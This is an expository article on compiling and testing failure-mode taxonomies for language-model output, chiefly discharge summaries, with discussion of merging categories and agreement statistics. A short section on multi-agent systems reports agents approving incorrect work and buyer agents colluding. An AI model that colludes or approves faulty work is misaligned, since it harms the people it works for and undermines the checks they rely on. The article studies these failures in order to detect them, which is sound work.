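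It also matters where the column for causes goes. Cruz and colleagues describe particular events, whose causes someone may be able to establish, but a taxonomy lists types of failure. A type such as "leaves out an allergy" has no single cause, so a column beside it in the taxonomy could only list possible causes, and that list would need revising whenever the hospital changed its software.

The cause column therefore fits better in the record of individual cases. Reviewers can assign the failure mode first, without seeing any suggested cause, and engineers can add the cause later if they find it. If the engineers then revise their explanation for an omitted allergy, the count of omitted allergies stays the same.

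## Merging duplicates and fixing the level of detail

After the compilers remove the two causes and the effect, the example pool has 11 entries about discharge summaries, some of which overlap. For each pair of entries, the compilers can ask whether a reviewer would mark the same passage for the same reason under both.

Suppose a summary lists diabetes but the patient's record never mentions it. A reviewer using the entry "invents a diagnosis" and one using "hallucination" would both underline "diabetes" because nothing in the record supports it, so these two entries can be merged. A reviewer using "adds a drug never given" would also search the record and find no support, but would underline a different passage. Merging this entry with the other two is optional, because it would group related failures rather than remove a duplicate.

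"Wrong dose" and "dose unit changed" overlap more directly. If the prescription is for 5 mg and the summary has 5 g, the reviewer would mark the same passage for both. "Wrong date of surgery" applies to a different passage, but it also describes a value that differs from the one in the record. For the three omissions, there is no text in the summary to underline, so the reviewer marks a line in the record instead.

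"States a ruled-out disease as present" stays separate from unsupported content because reviewers have to check for it differently. A reviewer who searches the record for "pneumonia" will find the word, and may accept the summary without reading on to where the doctors excluded the disease. A separate entry reminds the reviewer to read on. "Repeats itself" also stays separate, because a reviewer can recognise repetition without opening the record.

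| Mode | Raw entries | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported content | Invents a diagnosis; adds a drug never given; hallucination | Nothing in the record on this point |
| Omission | Leaves out an allergy; missing follow-up appointment; omits pending results | A relevant item in the record but not in the summary |
| Altered value | Wrong dose; dose unit changed; wrong date of surgery | A different value for the same item |
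| Reversed negation | States a ruled-out disease as present | The opposite statement in the record |
| Repetition | Repeats itself | The same information twice in the summary |

### What merging loses

A missing penicillin allergy and a missing routine appointment now each count as one omission. If one model leaves out ten allergies and another leaves out ten routine appointments, the two get the same score, although the first model's omissions are far more dangerous.

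One remedy is to keep the old entries as subtypes, so that "omission" has separate lines for allergies, appointments and pending results. Reviewers can still add up the lines to get a total. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), which presents the Scarecrow scheme for marking errors in machine-written text, encourages researchers using the scheme to fall back on coarser categories. Similarly, a reviewer who can't decide between subtypes could record just "omission".

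The other remedy is to give each error a separate severity score, because the danger often depends on the patient. A missing appointment could be for a routine blood pressure check or for a scan of a shadow on the lung. But reviewers who only score severity may forget to check for allergies, and the hospital panels showed how easily people overlook omissions. Using both therefore seems best, with subtypes for the few items that reviewers must always check.

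### Broad or narrow

Merging categories can make them clearer or more confusing. Zou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Classification Taxonomy for Grammatical Errors*, tested this on four taxonomies of mistakes by learners of English. They classified 487 sentences with one error each, merged some of the categories in each taxonomy, and compared coverage, exclusivity and balance. Coverage is the share of errors that fit a category other than "other". Exclusivity falls when the model GPT-4o more often assigns several categories to the same error with high confidence. Balance is 1 when the errors are spread evenly over the categories.

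| Taxonomy | Coverage | Exclusivity | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 0.698 → 0.715 | 0.842 → 0.886 | 0.687 → 0.662 |
| 1974 | 0.160 → 0.183 | 0.703 → 0.774 | 0.210 → 0.178 |
| 2017 | 0.979 → 0.984 | 0.921 → 0.932 | 0.829 → 0.786 |
| 2023 | 0.924 → 0.925 | 0.877 → 0.830 | 0.878 → 0.834 |

Coverage rose slightly because the new definitions were wider. In the 1973 taxonomy, for example, three specific kinds of verb error became errors "related to verb use". Merging alone can't raise coverage, because a merged category contains only what its parts did.

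Merging reduced overlap in the 2017 taxonomy because it combined categories that shared errors, such as errors with particles and errors with prepositions. In the 2023 taxonomy, merging the distinct categories of spelling, contractions and capitalisation into "single-word level error" created an overlap with pronoun errors. Someone compiling a list of medical failures could make the same mistake by creating a mode called "medication error", since a missing drug would fit both that and "omission".

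Narrow categories don't guarantee coverage either. The 1974 taxonomy has dozens of them, including one for misplacing the word "while", but none for spelling or punctuation. As a result, 84% of the errors ended up in "other".

Zou and colleagues treat an even distribution of errors across modes as a virtue, which is questionable for a list of failures because a system may fail mostly in one way. Hose and colleagues, for example, found that 83% of an AI scribe's errors were omissions. Still, a mode that contains most of the errors is the first place to add subtypes.

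*Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), a study of errors that models make when labeling text, recommends starting with a small taxonomy and adding subtypes only for errors that recur. This is good advice for common failures, but a rare and dangerous one, such as a summary that names the wrong kidney, deserves its own subtype even if it has occurred only once.

Compilers who combine several published lists face a similar choice. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) arranges error types from earlier taxonomies in a hierarchy, with specific errors under more general ones, so that researchers can compare datasets with different levels of detail. To fit four datasets, it uses only the coarsest level and drops discourse errors, which were uncommon and absent from most of the data. This is reasonable for comparing datasets, but a safety list made this way would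 omit the failures that few people had recorded.

### One error, two categories

*A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) defines a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each divided into characteristics so that every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. For generated text, the object should be a single error, because one summary can contain both an omission and a wrong dose.

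Their definition also offers a way to solve the "medication error" problem. One dimension can cover the kind of failure, and another its subject, such as medication, allergies or appointments. A missing drug is then an omission in the first dimension and a medication error in the second, so no one has to choose between the two labels.

Some errors still fit two categories. If a patient is allergic to penicillin and the summary says "no known allergies", the summary omits the allergy and states the opposite. Van Miltenburg and colleagues describe four ways to handle such cases. Reviewers can assign each category a fraction of the error, mark both categories, report ambiguous cases separately, or follow a fixed order of preference. Marking both is cautious, but it counts one error twice. A fixed order is easiest to apply. For the five modes, it could put reversed negation first, then altered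 value, then omission and unsupported content.

For computer-written basketball reports, Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, instead had annotators choose the reading with the fewest mistakes. In one example, a report gave Lou Williams 30 points and 6 rebounds, but Williams had 14 and 1, and Solomon Hill had 30 and 6. This could be marked as two wrong numbers or one wrong name, so under the rule annotators would mark the name.

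In medicine, the rule of assuming the fewest mistakes could hide the danger of an error. Suppose a patient takes 3 mg of warfarin in the evening and 10 mg of another drug in the morning, and the summary lists "warfarin 10 mg in the morning". Under the rule, this is one wrong drug name, but a patient who follows the summary takes more than three times the prescribed dose of warfarin. Reviewers can still use the rule to keep counts consistent, as long as they score severity by what would happen if somebody acted on the text.

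### The use and danger of "other"

A list needs an "other" category because no panel thinks of everything. Without one, reviewers must either ignore an unfamiliar failure or force it into a mode that doesn't fit. But reviewers can also use "other" to avoid the effort of classifying an error. In Thomson and Reiter's pilot, some annotators used it extensively, even for errors that belonged elsewhere. After the instructions made it a last resort, it contained only 3 of 418 errors. The three annotators reached no majority on another 21.

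A nearly empty "other" category is weak evidence of coverage, because reviewers may have obeyed the instruction to avoid it. Reviewers should have to describe each failure they put there, and the compilers should read the descriptions after every round and publish examples, as van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend. If several reviewers describe the same failure, the compilers should add a mode for it.

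Thomson and Reiter also considered a "nonsense" category for sentences with too many errors to separate, but rejected it because it was hard to define and they wanted to limit the number of categories. They had already dropped "incorrect referring expression" because some annotators struggled to understand it. Categories that linguists or programmers find meaningful are of little use on a list for doctors if the doctors can't apply them.

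### When to stop

Compilers can go on merging and splitting for as long as they have patience. Nickerson and colleagues surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies and could not identify any method in 30 of them. In their own method, researchers first decide who will use the taxonomy and for what, then set the conditions for stopping. They revise the taxonomy in rounds, working either from examples or from concepts, and check the conditions after each round. The objective conditions include:

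- The researchers have examined every object, or a representative sample.
- Every category has at least one example.
- Nobody added, merged or split a category in the last round.
- No category duplicates another.

The taxonomy must also be concise, robust (detailed enough to tell objects apart), comprehensive, easy to extend and explanatory. Applying these conditions requires judgement, and conciseness can conflict with robustness because a shorter list usually makes fewer distinctions.

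The five-mode list is unfinished by these rules because the last round merged entries. The compilers would have to keep testing it on more failures until a round produces no changes. They wouldn't stop soon, because physicians at Stanford complained that a summary gave some details too little emphasis, and that complaint fits none of the five modes.

Nickerson and colleagues say researchers should find an example of every category or remove it. A safety panel should make an exception for severe failures, because some failures need to be listed before they happen. If a severe failure has no real example, the panel should keep the category and write an invented example for it.

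The method is widely used. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), for example, still uses the five qualities as stopping conditions. But in *An update for taxonomy designers*, Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021) examined 164 articles on taxonomies and found that researchers applied methods inconsistently, often described their work unclearly and rarely evaluated the taxonomies they built.

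### From 17 classes to 43

*A Taxonomy for Advancing Systematic Error Analysis* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) documented such a cycle for an older task, using software to search patients' records for set concepts, such as a fall or an episode of confusion. One researcher drafted the first definitions from 19 articles and three colleagues revised them, producing 17 classes of error.

The team then ran two existing programs, one for delirium and one for falls, on records from two other health care organisations, and collected 2,804 errors. Two experienced researchers classified samples of these. Their agreement was 0.71 in the first round and 0.75 in the second, measured as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and does not correct for chance. The most disputed classes, presumably as shares of all disagreements, were:

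| Class | Share |
|---|---|
| Exclusion | 20% |
| Missing annotation | 18% |
| Implied inference | 16% |
| Certainty | 10% |
| Absence of context | 9% |

Several of these depend on how much a reader may infer from a text. Fu and colleagues settled the disagreements in three rounds of meetings and clarified the definitions. Researchers who later commented on the taxonomy also found "certainty" and "implied inference" hard to tell apart. People compiling a list for discharge summaries are likely to have similar trouble with overstated certainty.

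Applying the list to all 2,804 errors later led to new subclasses, such as "patient education" under "exclusion". Trials at three other institutions added two classes, and a comparison with 30 newer papers added four more, including typographical errors. The final list has 43 classes. Fu and colleagues measured the agreement of 0.75 before these additions, so it does not show how consistently people can apply the finished list.

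Some users probably don't need all 43 classes. "Missing annotation", which covers mistakes in the human reference rather than the software, accounted for 58% of the 2,804 errors, and "negation" for another 22%. "Homonym" accounted for only one error (0.04%). Even so, 31 errors fitted no class. In a breast cancer study at another institution, reviewers could not classify 11 errors (22%), largely because they could see only single sentences, a problem that more classes would not have solved.

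Many of the classes name linguistic causes, which creates more overlaps. In one case, the software missed a patient's confusion in a sentence saying that the family reported the patient was fine in the morning but confused by the afternoon. Fu and colleagues suggest that both "subject" (who the sentence is about) and "negation" may explain the error. A list of observable failures would need only one entry for this error, a missed mention of confusion.

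### Combining radiotherapy lists

The i-SART project, an online safety tool for radiotherapy, had to merge lists from different hospitals. Silvis-Cividjian, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *i-SART*, started with 584 failure modes from five published papers and two unpublished hospital reports. They looked for duplicates in three ways:

- **Exact duplicates:** 57 entries matched another entry word for word.
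- **Different wording:** a search for words such as "wrong" and "poor" led to 37 duplicates.
- **Shared first part:** 130 entries described the same failure before a colon and gave different details after it.

Some entries turned up in more than one search. Removing 166 distinct duplicates left 418 failure modes.

Merging entries can take considerable judgement, as the third group shows. Four entries began with "Wrong CT scan for treatment planning", followed by details such as a poor choice of anatomical volumes or markers only partly inside the scan. Silvis-Cividjian and colleagues regarded these details as causes, so the four entries were candidates for merging. But a cut-off marker is also a failure that someone can see on the scan, so losing that detail in a merge would remove a useful check.

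*An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* (Sarchosoglou, Genitsarios and colleagues, 2026) describes the later version. The team combined 728 entries from eight published and two unpublished studies, then reduced them to 419. They assigned each entry to a step in a common map of the treatment process, which makes it easier to see whether two hospitals are describing the same failure. They also converted the studies' different severity scales into a single four-level scale, stored in a separate field. They hid the scores for occurrence and detectability from users because the data were too limited and inconsistent.

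The earlier version had 144 fewer raw entries but only one fewer failure mode at the end. The added studies can't have contributed only duplicates, because those on MRI-guided radiotherapy added many distinct failures. The team therefore probably merged or removed more of the older entries, but the totals don't show which ones. Users also submitted 14 failures during the trial, and several were missing from the database even though it combined ten studies. One of these was selecting the patient's body surface from the wrong phase of treatment.

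### Who should decide, and what to publish

In i-SART, software suggested possible duplicates and radiotherapy experts made the final decisions, so that no critical failure would be lost by mistake. This division of labour also suits lists written by language models, which contain duplicates too. A pharmacist, for example, may recognise different risks in two similar phrases that a programmer might merge.

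One expert should not decide alone which entries to merge. When two of the researchers working with Potts independently matched the risks on two lists, they agreed only moderately. Two people, at least one of them a clinician who uses such summaries, should therefore propose merges separately and then discuss their differences. They should also ask whoever wrote an unclear entry what it meant. If anyone can produce a summary in which one entry applies and the other doesn't, the entries are not duplicates, and the compilers should merge them only if they are willing to lose the distinction.

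The compilers should publish the raw entries with the finished list, and record who wrote each one (a code will do), which mode it went into and why. Without this, nobody can check the panel's coverage. Suppose three people list failures independently, and one writes down a missing allergy, another a missing appointment and the third missing test results. Each failure has a single mention, which suggests that the panel has missed others. Once the three entries are merged into "omission", all three people appear to have named the same failure, and the list looks complete. Estimates of what a panel missed should therefore use the entries after true duplicates are removed but before any broader grouping.

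The raw entries also make it possible to undo a merge. A hospital that wants to count missing allergies separately can restore that entry from the published record, with its original wording, without convening a new panel.

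## Testing a taxonomy on generated text

A trial on generated texts shows the compilers whether reviewers agree on each failure mode, whether they find failures the taxonomy doesn't cover, and whether some modes never occur.

When reviewers disagree, a definition is often unclear, though one reviewer may have missed something. A failure that fits no mode is direct evidence of a gap in the taxonomy. A mode that reviewers never used is harder to interpret, because the trial may have been too small to include an example. A failure that occurs in one summary in 100 has only a 30% chance of appearing at least once in 36 summaries. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 summaries.

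### Agreement beyond chance

If a failure is rare, two reviewers will both answer "no" for most texts, and would do so even if they marked texts at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose Anna and Ben check 100 summaries for omissions, which are common. Both mark an omission in 30 summaries and neither does in 50. Anna alone marks 12 and Ben alone marks 8, so they agree on 80 of the 100. Anna has marked 42 in total and Ben 38. At those rates, random marking would make both say "yes" for 0.42 × 0.38 = 16% of summaries and "no" for 0.58 × 0.62 = 36%, which adds up to 52%:

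kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

They then check the same summaries for a rare failure, such as stating that a patient has no allergies when the record lists one. Both mark one summary, neither marks 95, and each marks two that the other does not. They now agree on 96 summaries, but each has marked only three, so chance agreement is 0.03² + 0.97², or 94.2%:

kappa = (0.96 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942) ≈ 0.31

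The low kappa reflects a real problem. Anna and Ben marked five summaries between them and agreed on only one. If all five contain the failure, each of them missed two. But kappa is also unstable here, since it would have been 0.56 if Ben had marked one of the summaries that only Anna marked.

Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which uses the same formula but sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of texts that the reviewers mark. When p is small, the correction for chance is small too. Pakull and colleagues chose AC1 for their study of letters to cancer patients because most paragraphs had no errors. Seven oncologists checked 50 letters, with two assigned to each. AC1 was 0.72 for all errors and 0.94 for critical errors, which could harm a patient. Pakull and colleagues take the 0.94 as support for their critical error rate.

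For rare failures, however, AC1 can be high when reviewers hardly ever mark the same text:

| | Common failure | Rare failure | Rare failure, marked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 80% | 96% | 94% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Marked by both, as a share of those marked by either | 60% | 20% | under 2% |

The last column assumes that each reviewer marks 3% of the texts. The oncologists' critical errors were about as rare, with 42 annotations in the two main groups across 1,420 paragraph checks. If Pakull and colleagues calculated AC1 paragraph by paragraph, their 0.94 is roughly what random marking would have produced. The oncologists surely did not mark at random, but we can't tell from this coefficient how often they recognised the same critical error.

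For each mode, compilers should publish how many texts both reviewers marked, how many neither marked, and how many each marked alone, so that readers can calculate whichever agreement measure they trust. A single agreement figure for the whole list is of little use for safety, because the common modes dominate it. Compilers should not delete a dangerous mode just because its kappa is low. It is safer to have a third person check every text that either reviewer marked.

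Both reviewers may have missed failures among the 95 summaries that neither marked, and none of these measures would detect them. The compilers can plant the failure in, say, 20 of the 100 summaries and count how many each reviewer finds. Planted errors don't measure how often the model fails, but they give the compilers enough cases to test whether people can recognise the failure.

### The Geneva trial

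Reviewers applied the Geneva list to 36 summaries that one model had written about four patients. Their agreement on the failure modes improved from the first round to the second, reaching a "moderate-to-substantial" level, and their agreement on severity and detectability was good. Bednarczyk and colleagues give no coefficients in their abstract, but under the usual labels for kappa, moderate to substantial agreement covers values from 0.41 to 0.80.

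Results may have improved between rounds because the compilers clarified the definitions, or because the reviewers had more practice or settled on shared habits. If the reviewers saw the same summaries twice, they may also have remembered them. Only clearer definitions would help another hospital that adopted the list.

An experiment could separate these explanations. The compilers would give new reviewers the same training and a fresh set of summaries, with half the reviewers using the old list and half using the revised one. If those with the revised list agreed more, the list itself would have improved. Without this comparison, an agreement figure reflects both the list and the training. The oncologists in the tumour board study, for example, had an online session, two written guides, a decision tree and five practice letters, so a hospital that only emails the list to its doctors should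 expect less agreement.

Thirty-six summaries are enough to find out whether reviewers can use a list and which definitions confuse them. With several summaries per patient, the compilers can also see whether reviewers recognise the same failure in different words. But four patients are too few to estimate how often failures occur or to give much confidence in the list's coverage. If one patient in ten has a circumstance that leads to a particular failure, there is a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that none of the four has it, however many summaries are written about them.

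*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* used 100 randomly selected hospital stays, which would be a much better basis for judging coverage. But it included only stays of three to six days, so it left out the long, complicated ones whose records are probably hardest to summarise.

Using a single model creates a similar problem, because reviewers may become good at spotting that model's habits. Croxford and colleagues tested their questionnaire on summaries by three models of very different sizes, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B, and on records from several specialties. The Geneva list needs the same kind of test before anyone assumes it suits other models.

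### Nearly 13,000 sentences

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025) describes a much larger trial that used a much simpler list. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues examined 450 notes on primary care consultations, most of them mock. They ran 18 experiments with 25 notes each, changing the instructions or the steps that GPT-4 followed.

Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked each note. They looked for every sentence of the note in the transcript, then checked whether every clinically relevant sentence of the transcript was reflected in the note. The software highlighted the closest matches. This method is good for finding omissions, because reviewers don't have to notice unprompted that something is missing. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

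| | Unsupported content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.5%) | 1,712 (3.5%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (17% of errors) |
| Errors per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that hallucinations were more likely to be major (44% were) than omissions. But omissions were so much more common that there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A company that concentrated on hallucinations because of the 44% figure would be working on the smaller share of the major errors.

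The two percentages in the second row also have different denominators. The omission rate is measured against the transcript, so it falls when the transcript contains more greetings and small talk that nobody would want in a note. Errors per note are easier to compare. Rates per sentence can also look deceptively similar to rates per document. In the Stanford pilot that TechTarget reported on, 2% of summaries contained hallucinations, which seems close to the larger trial's 1.5% of sentences. But the notes in the larger trial averaged 29 sentences, so if the 191 unsupported sentences were scattered at random, about a third of the notes would contain at least one.

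The 1.5% is an average across experiments with good and bad set-ups, not the error rate of any one product. In one experiment, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. These 25 notes had 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. In another, clinicians wrote the notes, which had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. Of the two best set-ups, each tested on 25 notes, the first had one major hallucination and ten major omissions, and the second had two major hallucinations and no major omissions. These figures probably understate the errors somewhat, since Asgari and colleagues chose the two set-ups after seeing the results.

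The trial is less informative as a test of a taxonomy than its size suggests. The list had two main categories, with hallucinations divided into four types: 82 fabrications, 56 negations, 33 cases of mixing unrelated topics and 20 invented causes. These account for all 191 unsupported sentences. A changed dose presumably counted as a fabrication, but the totals do not show how many doses were changed. The 56 negations, which contradicted something in the consultation, support having a separate entry for reversed negation.

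Asgari and colleagues do not report in the article how often the two doctors disagreed. A senior clinician settled their disputes, so each sentence has one final answer, but readers cannot tell from those answers how clear the categories were. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product they were improving.

They assessed the major errors with a matrix that combines likelihood and harm. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* describes this as a welcome step towards a standard method. But the likelihood levels are coarse. "Medium" covers 10% to 60%, so an error could become almost six times as common without moving up a level.

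### Building the list from the outputs

Compilers can also start with the texts and build categories from what reviewers find in them. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that answers questions about scientific papers.

In the first phase, two scientists from NASA's Langley Research Center wrote 68 questions about their own papers and commented on the system's answers. The scientists and a model developer then labelled the failures described in these comments, producing 49 different labels. Both the scientists and the developer used 20 of these, while 14 came only from the developer and 15 only from the scientists. For one answer about testing a microphone array, the developer noted missing detail, while the scientist noted that the answer had skipped the main test, which came first and taught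 the team most of what it learned.

The whole team merged the labels in three two-hour meetings. It dropped "misleading" because the word describes a consequence of an error, not an error. The final list has 20 patterns in seven categories. One category, "system failures", includes causes such as not retrieving the right passage. Martin-Boyle and colleagues left this category out of the checklist for the next phase because the scientists could not have used it without knowing how language models work.

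In the second phase, ten other Langley scientists each asked 12 questions about their own papers. They first commented freely on the answers, then went through a checklist of 34 questions based on the list. The table gives the number of scientists who raised each of these failures:

| Failure | Free comments | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterprets the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Too wordy | 8 | 0 |
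| Misunderstands the question | 8 | 1 |
| Invents citation details | 1 | 8 |
| Invents page, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Confuses the order of events | 0 | 0 |

The checklist made little difference for failures the scientists already noticed, but it made a large difference for invented citations. Only one scientist had caught these unprompted, by spotting errors in their own name. The figure of eight is slightly uncertain because the paper's text identifies only five of these scientists.

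The scientists all used the checklist on their second reading, so some of the gain may come from rereading the answers. A group that read them twice without the checklist would have tested this. But rereading alone should have turned up more problems of every kind, and the gain was mostly in citations, which are easy to check once somebody thinks of it. So the checklist probably did help. Using it also tired the scientists, which is a reason to keep checklists short.

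The free comments revealed three kinds of hallucination that the first phase had not: invented equations, false technical content, and false claims about science beyond the paper. All seven categories also recurred, which is encouraging, but both groups worked at the same research centre and judged the same small model, Mixtral 8x7B. Each scientist judged answers about their own papers, so the study cannot show whether two people would mark the same answer the same way.

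The first team found confusion about the order of events in the generated text, but nobody in the second phase reported any. If the second phase had been the only trial, the compilers might have removed a real failure mode from the taxonomy.

### Agents that work in teams

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, also started from outputs. It covers systems in which several AI agents divide up a task and message each other. Reviewers apply it to the log of a run instead of a finished document. Its failure modes include stopping too early, ignoring another agent's input and approving incorrect work.

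According to *multi agent systems fail like organizations*, a blog post about the study, expert annotators read more than 150 logs and revised the categories until three annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88. This produced 14 modes in three groups. A language model then labelled the full collection, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts at 1,642 runs from seven systems. The model's kappa against human labels was 0.77, and 0.79 on two further systems. These figures show good agreement on which modes to assign, but they don't measure whether the list covers every failure.

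Later users have tested MAST's coverage by applying it to other systems. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines three failures by teams of forecasting agents. Two fitted MAST, but in the third the agents had drifted towards a middle estimate, which no single mode described well. The paper chose mode 2.4 as the closest and called it "state desynchronization", but *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses mode 2.4 to mean withholding information. Evidently, the definitions in a well-known list can change when other people use it, even if its entries are numbered.

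*Think Locally, Explain Globally* also compares failed runs with successful ones. GPT-OSS-120B approved incorrect work in 94% of its failed runs, but also in 50% of its successful ones. For Gemini-3-Flash, the figures were 66% and 14%. Looking only at failed runs would have led someone to overestimate how reliably this failure mode indicates a bad result. It can still be a sound entry, since an agent can approve a mistake and complete the task anyway, but people compiling a taxonomy should include successful texts when they test it.

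Compilers of a taxonomy can also find only the failures that occur in the systems they study. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, point out that lists such as MAST focus on agents that cooperate. They studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or companies, such as a buyer and a seller. Their 20 failure modes include some that arise from conflicting interests, such as collusion among buyers. Cemri and colleagues were unlikely to find such collusion in logs of cooperating agents, however many they read.

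### What each direction finds

Building a list of failures from outputs seems particularly good at finding those that do not look like errors. One of the Langley scientists asked how diffractive optics are made, and the system gave a mostly true description of their properties and uses, which did not answer the question. A panel that thought mainly about invented and missing facts could easily overlook this kind of failure, and a reviewer checking each sentence against the paper would find little wrong.

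Two studies independently found texts that wrongly reported information as missing. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe an answer saying that a paper did not state what type of microphone design it had developed, although the paper's purpose was to explain that design. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe an agent in a legal case that listed an expert report as "not provided" when another agent had it and nobody had asked for it. A discharge summary could make the same error by wrongly stating "allergies: not recorded". This may be more dangerous than leaving the line out, because it suggests to the next doctor that somebody has looked. Some of Asgari and colleagues' instructions told GPT-4 to write "not mentioned" where the transcript had nothing, so their notes could have contained this error too.

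But a failure can enter such a list only if it occurs in the sample and somebody notices it. The Langley scientists checked numbers and equations carefully and still overlooked most of the invented citations. If the first team had overlooked them too, its list would have had no entry for invented citations. A panel does not depend on a sample, but it may list failures that never happen and overlook strange ones that do.

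A trial can combine both directions if reviewers read each text twice. On the first reading, they mark anything wrong in their own words, before they have seen the list, so that it can't influence their comments. On the second, they apply the list. The free comments reveal gaps in the list, and the second reading measures agreement and catches failures that people tend not to look for.

### When an addition is correct

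Pakull and colleagues list the scheme by Asgari and colleagues among those that treat any addition to the source as an error. That rule suits a consultation note, which should contain only what happened in the consultation, but not a letter to a cancer patient, which has to explain terms in the tumour board's protocol.

Suppose such a letter contains ten explanations that are not in the protocol, and one of them is wrong. A reviewer who counted every unsupported statement would find ten errors, while an oncologist would find one. A second letter with no explanations would have no errors by the reviewer's count, so a hospital that relied on that count would choose it, even though it is the worse letter for a patient who can't understand it.

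Pakull and colleagues solved the problem by giving each error a scope. Reviewers compare what the letter says about the patient with the board's protocol (internal scope) and compare the explanations with medical knowledge (external scope):

| Type of error | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Wrong diagnosis or treatment | Wrong definition of a biomarker |
| Omission | Missing detail about the patient | Missing explanation |
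| Noise | Redundant detail from the protocol | Unrelated medical information |

Language errors form a fourth type. Under this scheme, a correct and useful explanation is not an error, but reviewers still have to check it. The results suggest that this check is necessary. External errors made up 12% of non-language errors when the model received only instructions, and 37% when it also received an oncologist's letter as an example.

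The example also led the model to copy facts that did not apply. In one case, the board had recommended that a patient be assessed for a clinical trial, but the letter recommended olaparib, a drug that appeared only in the example. The number of letters with at least one critical error rose from 5 of 25 to 10 of 25, although the differences between the two methods were not statistically significant. A reviewer who had learned to accept every addition as a helpful explanation might have missed the olaparib error.

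Compilers can test a list on good human-written texts to detect a poor fit before they use it on a model's texts. Pakull and colleagues had 47 letters by an experienced oncologist, 33 of which lay readers and clinicians had rated favourably in an earlier study. If reviewers applied a list to those letters and marked most of the explanations as unsupported content, the compilers would know to change their definition of unsupported content.

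## Language models as compilers of failure lists

People compiling a failure list can ask a language model to imagine failures, as if it were an extra panel member. It may suggest some that nobody has seen, though others will never occur. They can also give it failures that people or software have already found and ask it to sort them into types. These cases are real, but sorting them can't add a failure that is missing from the collection.

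### An extra panel member

Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, asked models to imagine how the Radiation Planning Assistant could fail. This software from the MD Anderson Cancer Center outlines organs on a scan and plans radiotherapy, so its failures are not errors in a text. Experts had already analysed it twice and found 68 failure modes the first time and 290 the second.

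The new team consisted of physicists, software developers and quality engineers with at least three years' experience of the system. Each member chose one of four models and questioned it repeatedly in their own way; one gave the model the user manual. The models produced 190 candidates. The team dropped 44 as meaningless or irrelevant (such as "hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions") and 67 as duplicates, which left 79.

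Nair and colleagues removed any items that were already on the earlier experts' lists, so none of the 79 appears there. They do not report how many they removed for this reason, so readers cannot tell how much of the experts' work the models could reproduce.

The study also did not give a new human panel the same amount of time, so it cannot show that models find more failures than people. When two hospital teams analysed the same antibiotics, most of the failures each team listed were missing from the other's list. A third group of experts would probably have found new failures in the planning software too. The people questioning the models knew the system well, so some of the ideas may have been theirs.

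Some of the 79 entries are not entirely new. The experts gave only three of them a risk priority number above 125. The highest, at 360, was "QA step bypassed", in which users skip their own checks because they assume that the software or a colleague has done them. An earlier analysis had already listed "necessary physics QA not performed". Nair and colleagues count the new entry separately because its cause is confusion about roles rather than too much trust in automation. But if causes are kept separate from failures, the two entries describe the same failure. The other two high-scoring entries, "responsibility silently deferred to others" and "no one designated to validate contours", are also reasons why a check might not happen, so under that rule all three could be merged into the earlier entry.

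The models and the experts scored the 79 failures very differently:

| Average score | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detectability | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Risk priority number | 110 | 36 |

Part of the gap comes from the method, because the team kept the higher-scoring version when two models suggested the same failure. The rankings also barely agreed. The concordance index, roughly the share of pairs that both sides put in the same order, was 0.53, and random ordering would give 0.5. Nair and colleagues call this "modest agreement", which overstates it.

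Users at two South African centres then commented on the ten failures the experts had scored highest. They accepted that staff might become complacent if they believed the software had "already checked everything", but said their own physicists and oncologists check every plan. They thought it unlikely that the wrong person could approve a prescription, and were more concerned about accidentally exporting the wrong plan. They had not encountered most of the ten failures. Their comments suggest that these failures are plausible, but the users did not review the other 69.

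Faught and colleagues ran a smaller test that does allow a comparison with people. They asked a language model to list ten failure modes of its own proposed use as a policy adviser. Six were among the 22 that their physicists had named, including the limited ability to handle updates, which every physicist listed. The other four were new. On average, each physicist contributed about two modes that none of the others had named, so four is a respectable number for a single list if they were sensible, but Faught and colleagues do not describe them.

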